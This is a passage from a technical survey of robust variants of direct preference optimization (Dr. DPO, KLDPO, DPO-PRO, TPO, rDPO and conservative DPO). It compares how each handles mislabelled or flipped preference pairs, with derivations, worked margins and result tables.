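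The same confusion of signs affects the paper's main guarantee, Theorem 4.2. In the theorem as stated, the loss under any Q in the ball is, with high probability, at most the Dr. DPO loss on N pairs plus an error term that vanishes as N grows. This bound would be valuable because the ball may contain a distribution that leaves out every mislabelled pair.

A simple test is to let Q be the data distribution P itself, which lies in every ball. The theorem then requires the average loss to be no greater than the Dr. DPO loss, apart from the error term. Jensen's inequality gives the reverse. Because −log is convex,

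−τ log E[exp(−ℓ/τ)] ≤ E[ℓ],

with equality only if all the losses are equal. In a large dataset where half the pairs have a loss of 0.1 and half a loss of 1.0, the average loss is 0.55, while the Dr. DPO loss at τ = 0.1 is 0.17. The theorem as stated is therefore false.

The proof, in an appendix, shows what went wrong. There the "loss" under Q is E_Q[log σ(m)], without a minus sign, and the Dr. DPO loss has lost its minus sign too. With these meanings the test case passes, but two slips remain. The proof omits the term τη from the KL dual. Its error term is also proportional to the upper limit of log σ(m), which cannot be positive, so the allowance for sampling error is zero or negative. Leaving sampling error aside and restoring τη, the valid result is

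E_Q[ℓ] ≥ L − τη for every Q in the ball.

This is a lower bound on the loss. It measures how well the model could do under the most favourable reweighting of the data, but it doesn't limit how high the loss could be under an unfavourable one.

In another appendix, Wu and colleagues write that the quantity to maximize is traditionally a loss but varies between applications. Dr. DPO counts as distributionally robust optimization under that broad definition, but meeting the definition does not provide the usual guarantee, which depends on maximizing the loss.

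Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024) provide better theory for this type of objective in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*. They bound the gap between the objective on n training examples and the expected loss in the population. Their bounds hold for losses without an upper limit, such as the pair loss, and shrink at a rate of n^(−1/2) if the squared loss has a finite average. They also prove guarantees for training data that contain noisy outliers.

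### Forgetting wrong labels or magnifying them

Birrell and Ebrahimi argue for optimism, which means shifting weight within the ball to lower the loss. Suppose a model has learned the general pattern in its data, and a few wrong labels contradict that pattern. Those labels have high losses, so the optimistic objective shifts weight away from them. The model then fits the remaining data better, which makes the wrong labels stand out even more. They call this process forgetting. Maximizing the loss over the ball instead gives more weight to the wrong labels, as the KLDPO example showed.

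The ANTIDOTE method fixes the radius and readjusts the temperature throughout training, whereas Dr. DPO fixes the temperature. For KL balls, its weights have the same exponential form as Dr. DPO's. For some other divergences, examples with a loss above a threshold have no influence. The threshold moves during training, so training can drop an example at one step and use it again later.

Birrell and Ebrahimi tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with half the labels corrupted at random. During training, the losses of the corrupted examples moved past the threshold while those of the clean ones mostly stayed below it, without the algorithm having any information about which labels were corrupted. With 60% of labels corrupted, the KL version reached 83% accuracy, compared with 39% for ordinary training.

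Chen, Chern and colleagues (2024) use a closely related method, which they describe as optimistic, in *Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation*. They minimize over both the model and the weights, and add a penalty of γ for each unit of total variation between the weighted and the original data. At the optimum, any example whose loss exceeds the lowest loss by more than γ gets zero weight, the examples with the lowest loss receive the freed weight, and the rest keep their original weight. Applied to comparison pairs with a lowest loss of 0.1, γ = 1 would discard every pair with a margin below about −0.7.

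All these arguments assume that a high loss usually means a wrong label. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, treat both directions as settings of one objective,

(1/t) log E[exp(tℓ)],

where t is the tilt. Dr. DPO has t = −1/τ, and the pessimistic KL objective has t = 1/τ. They present positive tilt as a way to promote fairness between groups and negative tilt as a way to limit the effect of outliers.

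Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, show how the right sign for the tilt depends on the task. In one experiment, 90% of the points lay around a straight line and 10% around a parallel line four units higher. A negative tilt recovered the main line, while a positive tilt pulled the fit towards the outliers. In another experiment, a classifier had to find the rare points. A negative tilt missed about half of them, while a positive tilt found nearly all but produced more false alarms.

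### Two older losses in disguise

On a full batch, Dr. DPO is equivalent to a loss that predates it by six years. The function −τ log falls as its argument rises, so minimizing the Dr. DPO loss is the same as maximizing E[σ(m)^(1/τ)]. With q = 1/τ, that is the same as minimizing the average of

(1 − σ(m)^q) / q.

This is generalized cross-entropy, which *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) introduced for classifiers. The two objectives have the same minimizers, and their full-batch gradients point in the same direction but differ in length by the factor 1/E[σ(m)^q].

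Zhang and Sabuncu define their loss for 0 < q ≤ 1, which corresponds to τ ≥ 1. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy, which for comparison pairs is the DPO loss. For τ below 1, the same formula applies, but q is outside their range.

ANTIDOTE's results give an indirect measure of how much the divergence ball adds to the older generalized cross-entropy loss. In the test with 60% corrupted labels, that loss reached 68% accuracy, 15 points below ANTIDOTE. With a fixed temperature, the KL version would be nearly equivalent to generalized cross-entropy with a matching exponent, so the gain probably comes from adjusting the temperature during training, which Dr. DPO does not do, or from tuning.

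At the default τ = 1, generalized cross-entropy reduces to 1 − σ(m) = σ(−m), the sigmoid loss. It runs from 1 for very negative margins to 0 for very positive ones. Reversing a label turns a loss of σ(−m) into σ(m), and the two always add up to 1. Suppose each label is wrong with the same probability ε, and let m be the margin towards the correct label. The expected loss on a pair is then

(1 − ε)σ(−m) + ε(1 − σ(−m)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(−m).

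Under uniform flips, a model's average noisy loss over all pairs is ε plus (1 − 2ε) times its clean loss. If ε is below one half, the same models minimize both losses, so the developer does not need to know ε.

Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, proved this for every loss whose values for the two labels add up to a constant. None of the standard convex losses meets this condition, including the logistic loss that DPO uses. The exponential loss, which the pessimistic KL objective reduces to on a full batch at τ = 1, doesn't meet it either.

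Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, apply symmetric losses to the DPO margin and call the result SymPO. On a full batch, SymPO with the sigmoid loss has the same minimizers as Dr. DPO at its default τ = 1, although they treat Dr. DPO as a different approach. This equivalence gives Dr. DPO at that setting a sound theoretical justification for robustness to random flips, though not the one in Theorem 4.2.

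Above τ = 1 the protection is only partial. For two responses, the bound of Zhang and Sabuncu says that training on uniformly flipped labels raises the clean loss by at most

ε(2^(1−q) − 1) / (q(1 − 2ε)).

At a flip rate of 20%, the bound is zero for τ = 1 and 0.28 for τ = 2. For comparison, an undecided pair has a loss of 0.59 at τ = 2. As τ grows further and the method approaches DPO, the bound becomes too large to be useful.

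Two facts limit the benefit of this tolerance. First, DPO also ranks the responses correctly under uniform flips if data is plentiful and the model is flexible enough to fit every comparison separately, as the first section showed. The sigmoid loss has the advantage when the model must compromise between comparisons, because its guarantee covers any class of models, including inflexible ones. Second, the guarantee concerns expected losses. In a finite dataset where each pair occurs once, a model can maximize the average of σ(m) by memorizing every label, right or wrong. Dr. DPO makes the wrong labels slower to learn, but a large model could still memorize them with enough passes through the data. Wu and colleagues trained for one pass in their main experiments.

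### What happens to honest disagreement

The sigmoid loss also changes what the model learns from correct labels. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) derives the loss's minimizer, which depends only on which label is more probable.

 

*Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* shows that the expected loss is linear in σ(m), so the best σ(m) is always 1 or 0. The optimal margin is therefore unlimited whether 51% or 99% of annotators prefer a response.

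The earlier example of workplace stress shows how this compares with the other methods. Seven annotators in ten prefer the sympathetic response, and m is the margin towards it. For τ above 1, setting the Dr. DPO gradient to zero gives

m = τ/(τ − 1) × log(0.7/0.3).

KLDPO, with τ + 1 in the denominator, reduced the margin below DPO's 0.85. Dr. DPO at τ = 2 doubles DPO's margin to 1.69, and at τ = 1 the margin grows for as long as training continues. This is an improvement if the three dissenters clicked on the wrong response by mistake, but if they chose deliberately, training discounts real preferences.

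Nishimori and colleagues offer a partial defence by proving that a model whose margins rank all responses correctly earns more true reward on average than its reference model, even if the sizes of the margins are wrong. This is a modest standard, because the reference model is only the starting point. In practice, training also stops long before the margins become extreme. With 40% of labels flipped, Wu and colleagues measured a KL divergence from the reference model of 7.96 for Dr. DPO and 8.32 for DPO, so Dr. DPO had not moved further from it than DPO had.

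### Where a pair has the most influence

Apart from the normalizing factor, which all pairs in a batch share, a pair pulls on the model with strength σ(m)^(1/τ) × (1 − σ(m)). Setting the derivative with respect to σ(m) to zero shows that the pull is strongest at

σ(m) = 1/(1 + τ), or m = −log τ.

At τ = 1 the peak is at m = 0, where the model is undecided. At τ = 0.5 it moves to a margin of 0.69, so the model learns most from pairs it already ranks as labelled. At τ = 2 it moves to −0.69. The table gives each pair's pull relative to that of an undecided pair.

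| Method | m = −4 | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 55 | 7.4 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| DPO | 1.96 | 1.76 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Dr. DPO, τ = 2 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Dr. DPO, τ = 1 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Dr. DPO, τ = 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.14 |

The row for τ = 1 is symmetric, so a flipped pair has exactly the same weight as it would with the correct label, but moves the model in the opposite direction. The net update therefore favors the correct label whenever most labels are correct. Under DPO, a flipped pair at a margin of −2 has more than seven times the weight of a correct pair at a margin of 2.

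Birrell and Ebrahimi describe the same pattern in ANTIDOTE. Training concentrates on examples the model fits moderately badly, because well-fitted examples have small gradients and the worst-fitted ones have small weights.

### Mistakes that reinforce themselves

The table also shows the main drawback, which is that Dr. DPO reduces the pull of a contradicted pair even if its label is correct. At τ = 1, a pair with a margin of −4 gets only 7% of the pull of an undecided pair, while DPO would give it almost twice the pull of an undecided pair. Ghosh and colleagues similarly note that filtering out suspicious examples can discard correct ones and lose information about the boundary between classes.

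At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so every margin is zero and all pairs have equal weight. If the model then generalizes something false from its first batches, correctly labeled pairs that contradict it lose weight, and the error becomes harder to undo.

How serious this is depends on the temperature. Return to the comparison on which seven annotators in ten agree. At τ = 1 or above, the gradient always points towards the majority's choice, however wrong the model is, although at τ = 1 the pull becomes weak when the margin is very negative. Below τ = 1, there is a point of no return at

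m = −τ/(1 − τ) × log(0.7/0.3).

For τ = 0.5 the threshold is −0.85. If what the model has learned from other pairs pushes the margin below that value, further training on this comparison moves the model towards the response that only three in ten prefer. For τ = 0.1 the threshold is −0.09, so a slight early mistake is enough to cause this. The default, τ = 1, is the lowest temperature at which it cannot happen.

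Systematic errors are a problem at any temperature, because the method follows the majority of labels even when they are wrong. In the earlier example of annotators biased towards long summaries, most labels were wrong, and DPO settled at a margin of −0.41 for the better, shorter summary. Dr. DPO would settle at −0.81 with τ = 2, and with τ = 1 the margin would keep falling.

In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on its own labels. They had it answer each problem from a mathematics competition 32 times, counted its most common answer as correct, and trained it on the resulting pairs with a version of Dr. DPO that reweights pairs within each prompt. Nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and the model's answers became almost unanimous while its accuracy fell to zero. Three other training methods also collapsed with this model on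 the same problems, so the wrong labels probably contributed more to the collapse than the reweighting did. The case still shows that a model's agreement with its labels is poor evidence that the labels are right.

Training can also be slow at τ = 1. Zhang and Sabuncu trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, using the multi-class counterpart of the sigmoid loss. Its accuracy never exceeded 38.3% in 2,000 passes through the data, while ordinary cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven. Preference training should be much less affected because it begins at σ(m) = 0.5, where the gradient is largest. A new classifier with a hundred classes gives the right one a probability of about 0.01, where the gradient is tiny. Wu and colleagues did find that Dr. DPO learned faster than DPO early in training.

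### Small batches

The equivalence with generalized cross-entropy holds for a full batch, but Dr. DPO, like KLDPO, reweights pairs within each small training batch. With a single pair, the logarithm cancels the exponential:

−τ log exp(−ℓ/τ) = ℓ.

When every pair in a batch has the same margin, Dr. DPO is the same as plain DPO at any temperature. In a batch of two at τ = 1, a flipped pair with a margin of −2 gets a weight of 0.24 if the other pair is correct and has a margin of 2. If the other pair is also flipped and has a margin of −2, both get a weight of 1 and contribute as much to the gradient as they would under DPO. If 40% of labels are flipped, 16% of batches of two contain two flipped pairs.

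This can happen by accident, because developers often save memory by processing a few pairs at a time and adding up the gradients before each update. If the code applies the Dr. DPO formula to each small group, the effective batch is that group, and with one pair per group the extra line of code does nothing.

Yıldırım and colleagues had the same problem when learning from a stream of single examples, and solved it by dropping the logarithm. With a tilt of −1/τ, their loss for one pair is −τσ(m)^(1/τ), which is generalized cross-entropy minus a constant. Each pair's weight then depends only on its own margin, so protection against flipped labels no longer depends on the batch size.

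## Letting the adversary change only the labels

KLDPO and Dr. DPO differ in which pairs they give more weight, but both reweight the prompt, responses and label together. A third group of methods leaves every pair's weight unchanged and lets the adversary change only the labels. The argument is that the developer can see which prompts and responses are in the dataset, and is unsure only which response people prefer.

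Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, explain why they restrict the adversary to the labels. Prompts come from a known pool and a known model usually writes the responses, so collecting more data reduces the uncertainty about both. More data reduces the uncertainty about preferences much less, because people differ, contradict themselves and change their minds between sessions, and language-model judges add errors of their own.

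Their second paper, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), gives an example from a maternal health programme whose staff can make only a limited number of phone calls each week. A language model turns an instruction such as "prioritize older individuals" into a reward function, a scoring rule that a planning algorithm uses to decide whom to call. To label a pair of these functions, an annotator has to judge which one leads to the better pattern of calls over time, but the instruction doesn't define "older", an ambiguity that more labels of this kind would not remove.

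Kim and colleagues object to reweighting whole pairs for two reasons. The adversary can put weight on very unlikely prompts or responses, which makes training too conservative and slows improvement on the data the model encounters. The min–max problem is also often intractable, so earlier methods approximate it. Both objections apply to WDPO, which alters the inputs and replaces the worst case with a gradient penalty. They apply less to KLDPO, because its adversary can only reweight pairs that are in the data and its weights are exact within each batch, although a batch only roughly approximates the dataset. The objection about conservatism doesn't apply to Dr. DPO, which is optimistic.

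### A ball around each preference

Their own method, DPO-PRO (DPO with Preference Robustness), starts from a soft label: an estimate q of the probability that annotators prefer y₁ to y₂. Let m be the margin towards y₁. If the true probability is p, the expected loss on the pair is

pℓ(m) + (1 − p)ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + (1 − p)m,

because reversing a label adds m to the loss. The expression is a straight line in p, so the adversary always moves p as far as the ball allows. It lowers p when the model favours y₁ and raises p when the model favours y₂. Either way, the label probability moves against the model's current preference.

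The ball limits the chi-squared divergence between p and q. With only two outcomes, that divergence is

(p − q)²/q + (p − q)²/(1 − q) = (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)).

Setting it equal to the radius ρ gives the worst case in closed form:

- p̂ = q − √(ρq(1 − q)), but not below 0, if m > 0;
- p̂ = q + √(ρq(1 − q)), but not above 1, if m < 0.

The limits at 0 and 1 matter only when the estimate is close to 0 or 1 and the model ranks the two responses the opposite way. At ρ = 0.1, for example, the lower limit applies when fewer than about 9% of annotators prefer the response that the model ranks higher.

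Substituting p̂ into the expected loss gives the ordinary DPO loss for the soft label q, plus a penalty of

√(ρq(1 − q)) × |m|,

or slightly less where a limit applies. The penalty grows with the model's confidence, whichever response it favours. For radii up to 1, its coefficient peaks at q = ½, and it falls to zero as q approaches 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues describe the result as a model that may be confident only where the preference signal is confident.

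The gradient for one pair is −(p̂ − σ(m))∇m, so a training step moves the model's probability σ(m) towards p̂ instead of q. Computing p̂ takes one square root per pair and uses no other pairs, so it works with any batch size, including a batch size of one, where KLDPO and Dr. DPO reduce to plain DPO.

If the model can fit each comparison separately, the best margin is log(p̂/(1 − p̂)) when p̂ and q are on the same side of one half, and zero otherwise. The table shows the effect at ρ = 0.1.

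| Estimate q | Penalty coefficient | Best margin, DPO | Best margin, DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.158 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.155 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.145 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 0.095 | 2.20 | 1.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.031 | 4.60 | 3.14 |

The penalty in the closed form has a kink at m = 0, so a weak preference leaves the model at a tie, as the row for q = 0.60 shows. Solving p̂ = ½ shows that this happens whenever q lies within ½√(ρ/(1 + ρ)) of one half. At ρ = 0.1, the model learns nothing from any comparison on which annotators split more evenly than about 65 to 35. At ρ = 0.008, the smallest radius Kim and colleagues tried, the range of q shrinks to between 0.46 and 0.54.

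In the workplace stress example, where seven in ten annotators prefer the sympathetic response, DPO-PRO therefore shrinks the margin from 0.85 to 0.22. KLDPO at τ = 1 shrank it to 0.42, and Dr. DPO at τ = 2 doubled it. DPO-PRO is still pessimistic, like KLDPO, even though its adversary can change only the labels. But this restriction limits each pair's influence, so a pair that the model contradicts may count somewhat more than under DPO but can never dominate the batch.

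### Where the estimate comes from

Most preference datasets record one label per pair, but DPO-PRO needs a probability. If several annotators judged the same pair, the developer can average their votes. If a language model is the judge, the developer can ask it repeatedly and average the answers, ask it for a numerical score, or read off the probabilities it assigns to the two possible verdicts. The Bradley–Terry formula converts a reward model's scores to a probability.

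When a pair has only a single yes-or-no label, q is 1 or 0, so q(1 − q) is zero, p̂ = q, and the loss is exactly the DPO loss. The ball cannot give any probability to the opposite label, just as a chi-squared ball over pairs cannot add a pair absent from the data. This leaves single labels unprotected, although they need protection most because there is no second vote to check them against. Kim and colleagues present the result as a convenience, since one formula then covers both kinds of data and treats single labels as ground truth.

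To fix this, they first smooth the labels, replacing 1 with 1 − ε and 0 with ε for some small ε. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, a recorded preference for y₁ becomes q = 0.9, and the adversary lowers it to 0.81 when the model also ranks y₁ higher. The penalty coefficient is then the same for every pair, so the method can no longer distinguish close preferences from clear ones, which was the main advantage of using q.

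### Letting a share of each label flip

A total variation ball avoids the problem because it can give probability to an outcome that the data lack. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, use one for single labels. (They call it a Wasserstein ball with a cost of 1 for reversing a label, which for two outcomes is the same thing.) The adversary may reverse each recorded label with any probability e up to ρ. With m now the margin towards the recorded winner, the expected loss is

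ℓ(m) + em.

If m is positive, the adversary chooses e = ρ. If m is negative, reversing the label would lower the loss, so it chooses e = 0. The worst case is therefore

ℓ(m) + ρ · max(m, 0).

For positive m the slope is −σ(−m) + ρ, which is zero at

m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ).

In plain DPO, a larger margin on the recorded label always lowers the loss. With this adversary, the loss stops falling once the margin reaches 2.94 for ρ = 0.05 or 1.39 for ρ = 0.2, and for ρ of one half or more the best margin is zero.

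The penalty applies only to pairs where the model's preference matches the label. A flipped label that doesn't match the model's preference keeps its full DPO gradient, so the adversary, unlike Dr. DPO, does not reduce the influence of a suspected error. It helps later, if the model memorizes the error, because the loss penalizes any increase in the margin towards the wrong response beyond the cap. The same cap also limits the margin on correctly labeled pairs, including those on which every annotator would agree.

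Tri-level preference optimization (TPO) adds two more adversaries. One shifts the numerical representation of each prompt in the direction that raises the loss most. The other moves weight towards groups of pairs with high losses, while keeping the group weights within a set distance of the groups' shares in the training data.

Jian and Yang tested the three parts separately on an emotion dataset. In one test they changed the mixture of two reward functions that determined the preferences, which is the kind of shift a label adversary should handle. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, the label part alone raised average accuracy from DPO's 82.9% to 83.3%, and accuracy in the worst-served group from 78.2% to 80.0%. The prompt part alone raised them further, to 85.0% and 83.0%. Varying the prompts therefore helped more than varying the labels even when the preferences shifted, which counts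 against the claim that the labels are the part to protect.

With the rest of the method unchanged, raising the label radius ρ from 0 to 0.05 improved instruction-following scores on the OpenLLM Leaderboard from 50.8 to 53.1 for a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model and from 63.5 to 65.6 for a 3-billion-parameter one. At 8 billion parameters, ρ = 0.005 raised the score from 77.6 to 79.6, but it was 77.5 at ρ = 0.01. Scores on the other five benchmarks changed by at most 1.6 points.

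### When the model writes the responses

In online training, the current model writes both responses, and an oracle, which may be a group of annotators or a reward model, picks the winner. Errors in the oracle can then compound, because the model produces more of whatever the oracle wrongly rewards. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, guard against this with a label-only ball around the oracle's preference probability. The true probability may differ from the oracle's by up to ρ on every comparison at once.

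Li, Gaur and Aggarwal assume that the oracle's probability stays away from 0 and 1, so the adversary can always move it in either direction. The worst case then adds exactly ρ times the average of |m| to the loss, which penalizes confidence in either response. Because this average is taken over responses the model produces, it changes as the model learns, and the objective is no longer convex. They prove that their training algorithm still approaches a point where the objective is nearly flat, but only for log-linear models with a finite set of responses.

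The experiment is small, with twelve candidate responses per prompt and a model with seven parameters. The oracle had a bias of up to 0.075 towards a stylistic feature wherever that feature conflicted with true quality. Robust training reduced the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932 and improved it in all ten runs, but raised the loss under the true preferences from 0.6923 to 0.6931. The latter figure is log 2, the loss of a model that gives both responses in every comparison an equal chance of being preferred. The average gap between the log-probability ratios of two responses also fell from 0.49 to 0.0025, so the robust model withstood the biased oracle by barely favoring any response over another. Ordinary training had barely improved on log 2 either, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases where there is more to learn.

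### From pairs to rankings

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) extends the total variation ball to datasets that rank several responses to a prompt. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best response from the whole list, then the best of those remaining, and so on. Each choice contributes a term to the loss, and with two responses the total is the DPO loss.

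The adversary may replace the recorded ranking with any other, with probability up to ρ. It puts all of that probability on the single worst ranking, so the robust loss is

(1 − ρ) × (loss on the recorded ranking) + ρ × (loss on the worst ranking).

Sorting is enough to find the worst ranking, even though ten responses have more than 3.6 million possible rankings. If two neighbours in a ranking have the higher-scoring response first, swapping them changes one term of the loss and always increases the loss. Repeating such swaps puts the responses in ascending order of the model's scores, so the worst ranking is the reverse of the model's own ranking. With two responses, the formula reduces to ℓ(m) + ρ · max(m, 0).

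Wu, Qian and colleagues corrupted some of the rankings in UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, before training on it. The harshest corruption moved a lower-ranked response to first place. On held-out prompts, they then measured the rank correlation between the model's order and the clean order (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated).

| Model and training data | No adversary | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 |
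|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, clean | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 40% of top ranks wrong | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, all top ranks wrong | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3-8B, clean | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Qwen3-8B, 40% of top ranks wrong | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-8B, all top ranks wrong | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

Compared with no adversary, a radius of 0.05 did slightly worse on clean data and better under corruption, most of all when every top rank was wrong. A radius of 0.10 did worse in all six rows. In the hardest case, the 8B model with all top ranks wrong, reweighting whole pairs did worse than pairwise DPO, which scored 0.039. KLDPO scored −0.016 and a total variation ball over pairs scored −0.056. These results support the complaint about whole-pair adversaries, at least where the labels are bad.

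The worst-case guarantee doesn't explain the gain at ρ = 0.05. When every recorded ranking is wrong, the true ranking lies at a total variation distance of 1 from the recorded one, far outside the ball of radius 0.05, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The penalty probably helps by discouraging the model from fitting bad rankings with great confidence.

Likewise, if a pair's recorded label is wrong, a small ball around that label doesn't contain the right answer. The guarantee makes sense only for a ball around a probability, such as the share of annotators who prefer y₁. It then bounds the average loss for any population whose preferences stay inside the ball for every pair, provided that the prompts and responses stay the same.

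### A confident judge can be wrong

DPO-PRO gives little protection against confident errors in q, because its penalty is largest when q is near 0.5. Suppose a language-model judge consistently favours long answers and gives a verbose, false one q = 0.99. At ρ = 0.1, the adversary can lower that only to 0.96, and the model still learns a margin of 3.14 in favour of the false answer. Asking the judge ten times does not help, because it repeats the same mistake. Reward models raise a similar problem when their scores differ by large amounts. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns nearly every comparison into a q close to 0 or 1, and the method reverts to DPO.

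The total variation ball doesn't depend on the judge's confidence, but it treats all labels as equally doubtful. In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) object to treating all labels as equally reliable, because annotators vary in expertise, follow inconsistent instructions and sometimes make little effort. These are also reasons not to use a uniform radius. TPO can set a different radius for each group, but this helps only if the developer knows which groups are careless.

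### Every label doubtful at once

All these methods bound each pair separately, which has the drawback that the adversary can use its full allowance on every pair at the same time. When q is an average of N independent votes, its standard error is √(q(1 − q)/N). DPO-PRO's adversary moves q by exactly this amount when ρ = 1/N. For the public health task, Kim and colleagues queried their judge ten times per pair and set ρ = 0.1, so the adversary moved each estimate by one standard error.

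An error of that size is ordinary for any one pair. But independent errors would fall in both directions and largely cancel in what the model learns across pairs, whereas the adversary moves the estimates for all 9,500 pairs in the dataset against the model. A single limit on the total divergence would rule this out, but the adversary would then have to choose how to divide it among the pairs, and the simple formula for each pair would be lost.

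Errors with a common cause do push in the same direction, and DPO-PRO's caution is more useful against them. In the earlier example of careless annotators, only 40% of the labels favoured the better, shorter summary, so DPO learned to prefer the long one, and Dr. DPO would prefer it even more strongly. DPO-PRO at ρ = 0.1 treats the two summaries as tied, which avoids the false preference but doesn't recover the true one. It would also treat a genuine 60–40 preference as a tie.

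When labels are flipped uniformly at random, the adversary makes the error worse, because the flips have already pulled every preference towards a tie and the adversary pulls it further. In the earlier example, the flips cut DPO's best margin from 2.20 to 1.05, and DPO-PRO at ρ = 0.1 lowers it to 0.41. Correcting the error would mean raising the margin, which requires an estimate of how often labels flip.

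## Correcting for a stated flip rate

A developer who knows how often labels flip can build the flip rate ε into the loss instead of using an adversary. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that every label then has the same probability of flipping, which is below one half.

Let m be the margin towards the recorded winner. Under this model the recorded label has probability (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), and the textbook approach is to minimize the negative logarithm of that probability, here called the exact likelihood loss:

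−log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)].

Two other losses are better known. Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the original DPO paper, proposed conservative DPO in 2023:

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m).

This is label smoothing, an older remedy for overconfident classifiers: training treats every label as correct with probability 1 − ε. By Jensen's inequality the result is never below the exact likelihood loss. Chowdhury and colleagues propose rDPO (robust DPO) instead:

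[(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

The two formulas are easy to confuse. For example, *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives the conservative formula, with its plus sign, under the name rDPO.

### Opposite signs

Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, each loss is the DPO loss plus a straight line:

- conservative DPO: ℓ(m) + εm;
- rDPO: ℓ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.2, both methods assume that a fifth of the labels are wrong, but their extra terms have opposite signs. Conservative DPO's term is +0.20m, which penalizes confidence in the recorded label to limit how much the model relies on any single label. rDPO's term is −0.33m, which rewards that confidence to compensate for the shrinkage that flips cause across the whole dataset.

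The table shows how strongly a pair pulls the model towards its label at ε = 0.2. This strength is σ(−m) for DPO, σ(−m) − ε for conservative DPO, and σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε) for rDPO.

| Loss | m = −4 | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| rDPO | 1.32 | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
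| Exact likelihood | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The exact likelihood gives little influence to a label to which the model assigns a low probability, because such a label is probably a flip. Dr. DPO does much the same, and as ε approaches one half, each label's influence under the exact likelihood becomes proportional to its influence under Dr. DPO at τ = 1. rDPO gives such a label more influence than DPO does. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that a flipped pair therefore pushes the model harder in the wrong direction, but fewer than half the pairs are flipped, so the average push is in the right direction.

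### Unbiased on average

The average is exactly right. Let m now be the margin towards the response the annotator truly preferred, and let c = ε/(1 − 2ε).

- With probability 1 − ε the label is correct, and the rDPO loss is ℓ(m) − cm.
- With probability ε the label is flipped. The margin towards the recorded winner is then −m, and the loss is ℓ(−m) + cm = ℓ(m) + m + cm.

The expected loss is therefore

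ℓ(m) + εm − (1 − 2ε)cm = ℓ(m),

which is the DPO loss on the true label. Flips add εm to the expected loss, and the correction takes exactly that amount away.

The same calculation for conservative DPO gives ℓ(m) + 2ε(1 − ε)m. Plain DPO would minimize the same loss if every label had gone through the flipping process twice. In the earlier example with p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, flips cut DPO's best margin from 2.20 to 1.05. Conservative DPO cuts it further, to 0.59, while rDPO restores it to 2.20.

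As Chowdhury and colleagues object, the exact likelihood loss is also biased in its average value, but this bias need not move its minimum. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Human Preferences Flip* that it has the same minimizer as the loss on clean data, and in the example it also gives 2.20. Both the unbiased loss and the exact likelihood loss can therefore recover the true preferences, provided the model is flexible enough to represent them.

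### What the correction costs

In the proof above, the losses for a flipped label and a correct one differ by m/(1 − 2ε), so rDPO becomes noisier as the model becomes more confident. At ε = 0.2 and a margin of 4, the loss is −1.32 for a correct label and 5.35 for a flipped one. The average is 0.02, as it should be, but the standard deviation is 2.67.

For log-linear models, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the distance between the fitted parameters and the true ones is, with high probability, at most of order

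1/(γβ(1 − 2ε)√λ) × √(d/n),

where n is the number of pairs and d the number of parameters. The quantity λ measures how widely the feature differences between responses vary, and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins the model can reach. The rate in n is the same as for DPO on clean labels, and faster than the n^(−1/4) that Xu, Vemuri and colleagues proved for KLDPO. Flips only multiply the bound by 1/(1 − 2ε). To offset that factor, a developer needs 2.8 times as many pairs at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. If the reference model's responses cover the features well, a similar bound holds for the reward that the trained model gives up relative to the best possible one.

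### Label smoothing as a worst case

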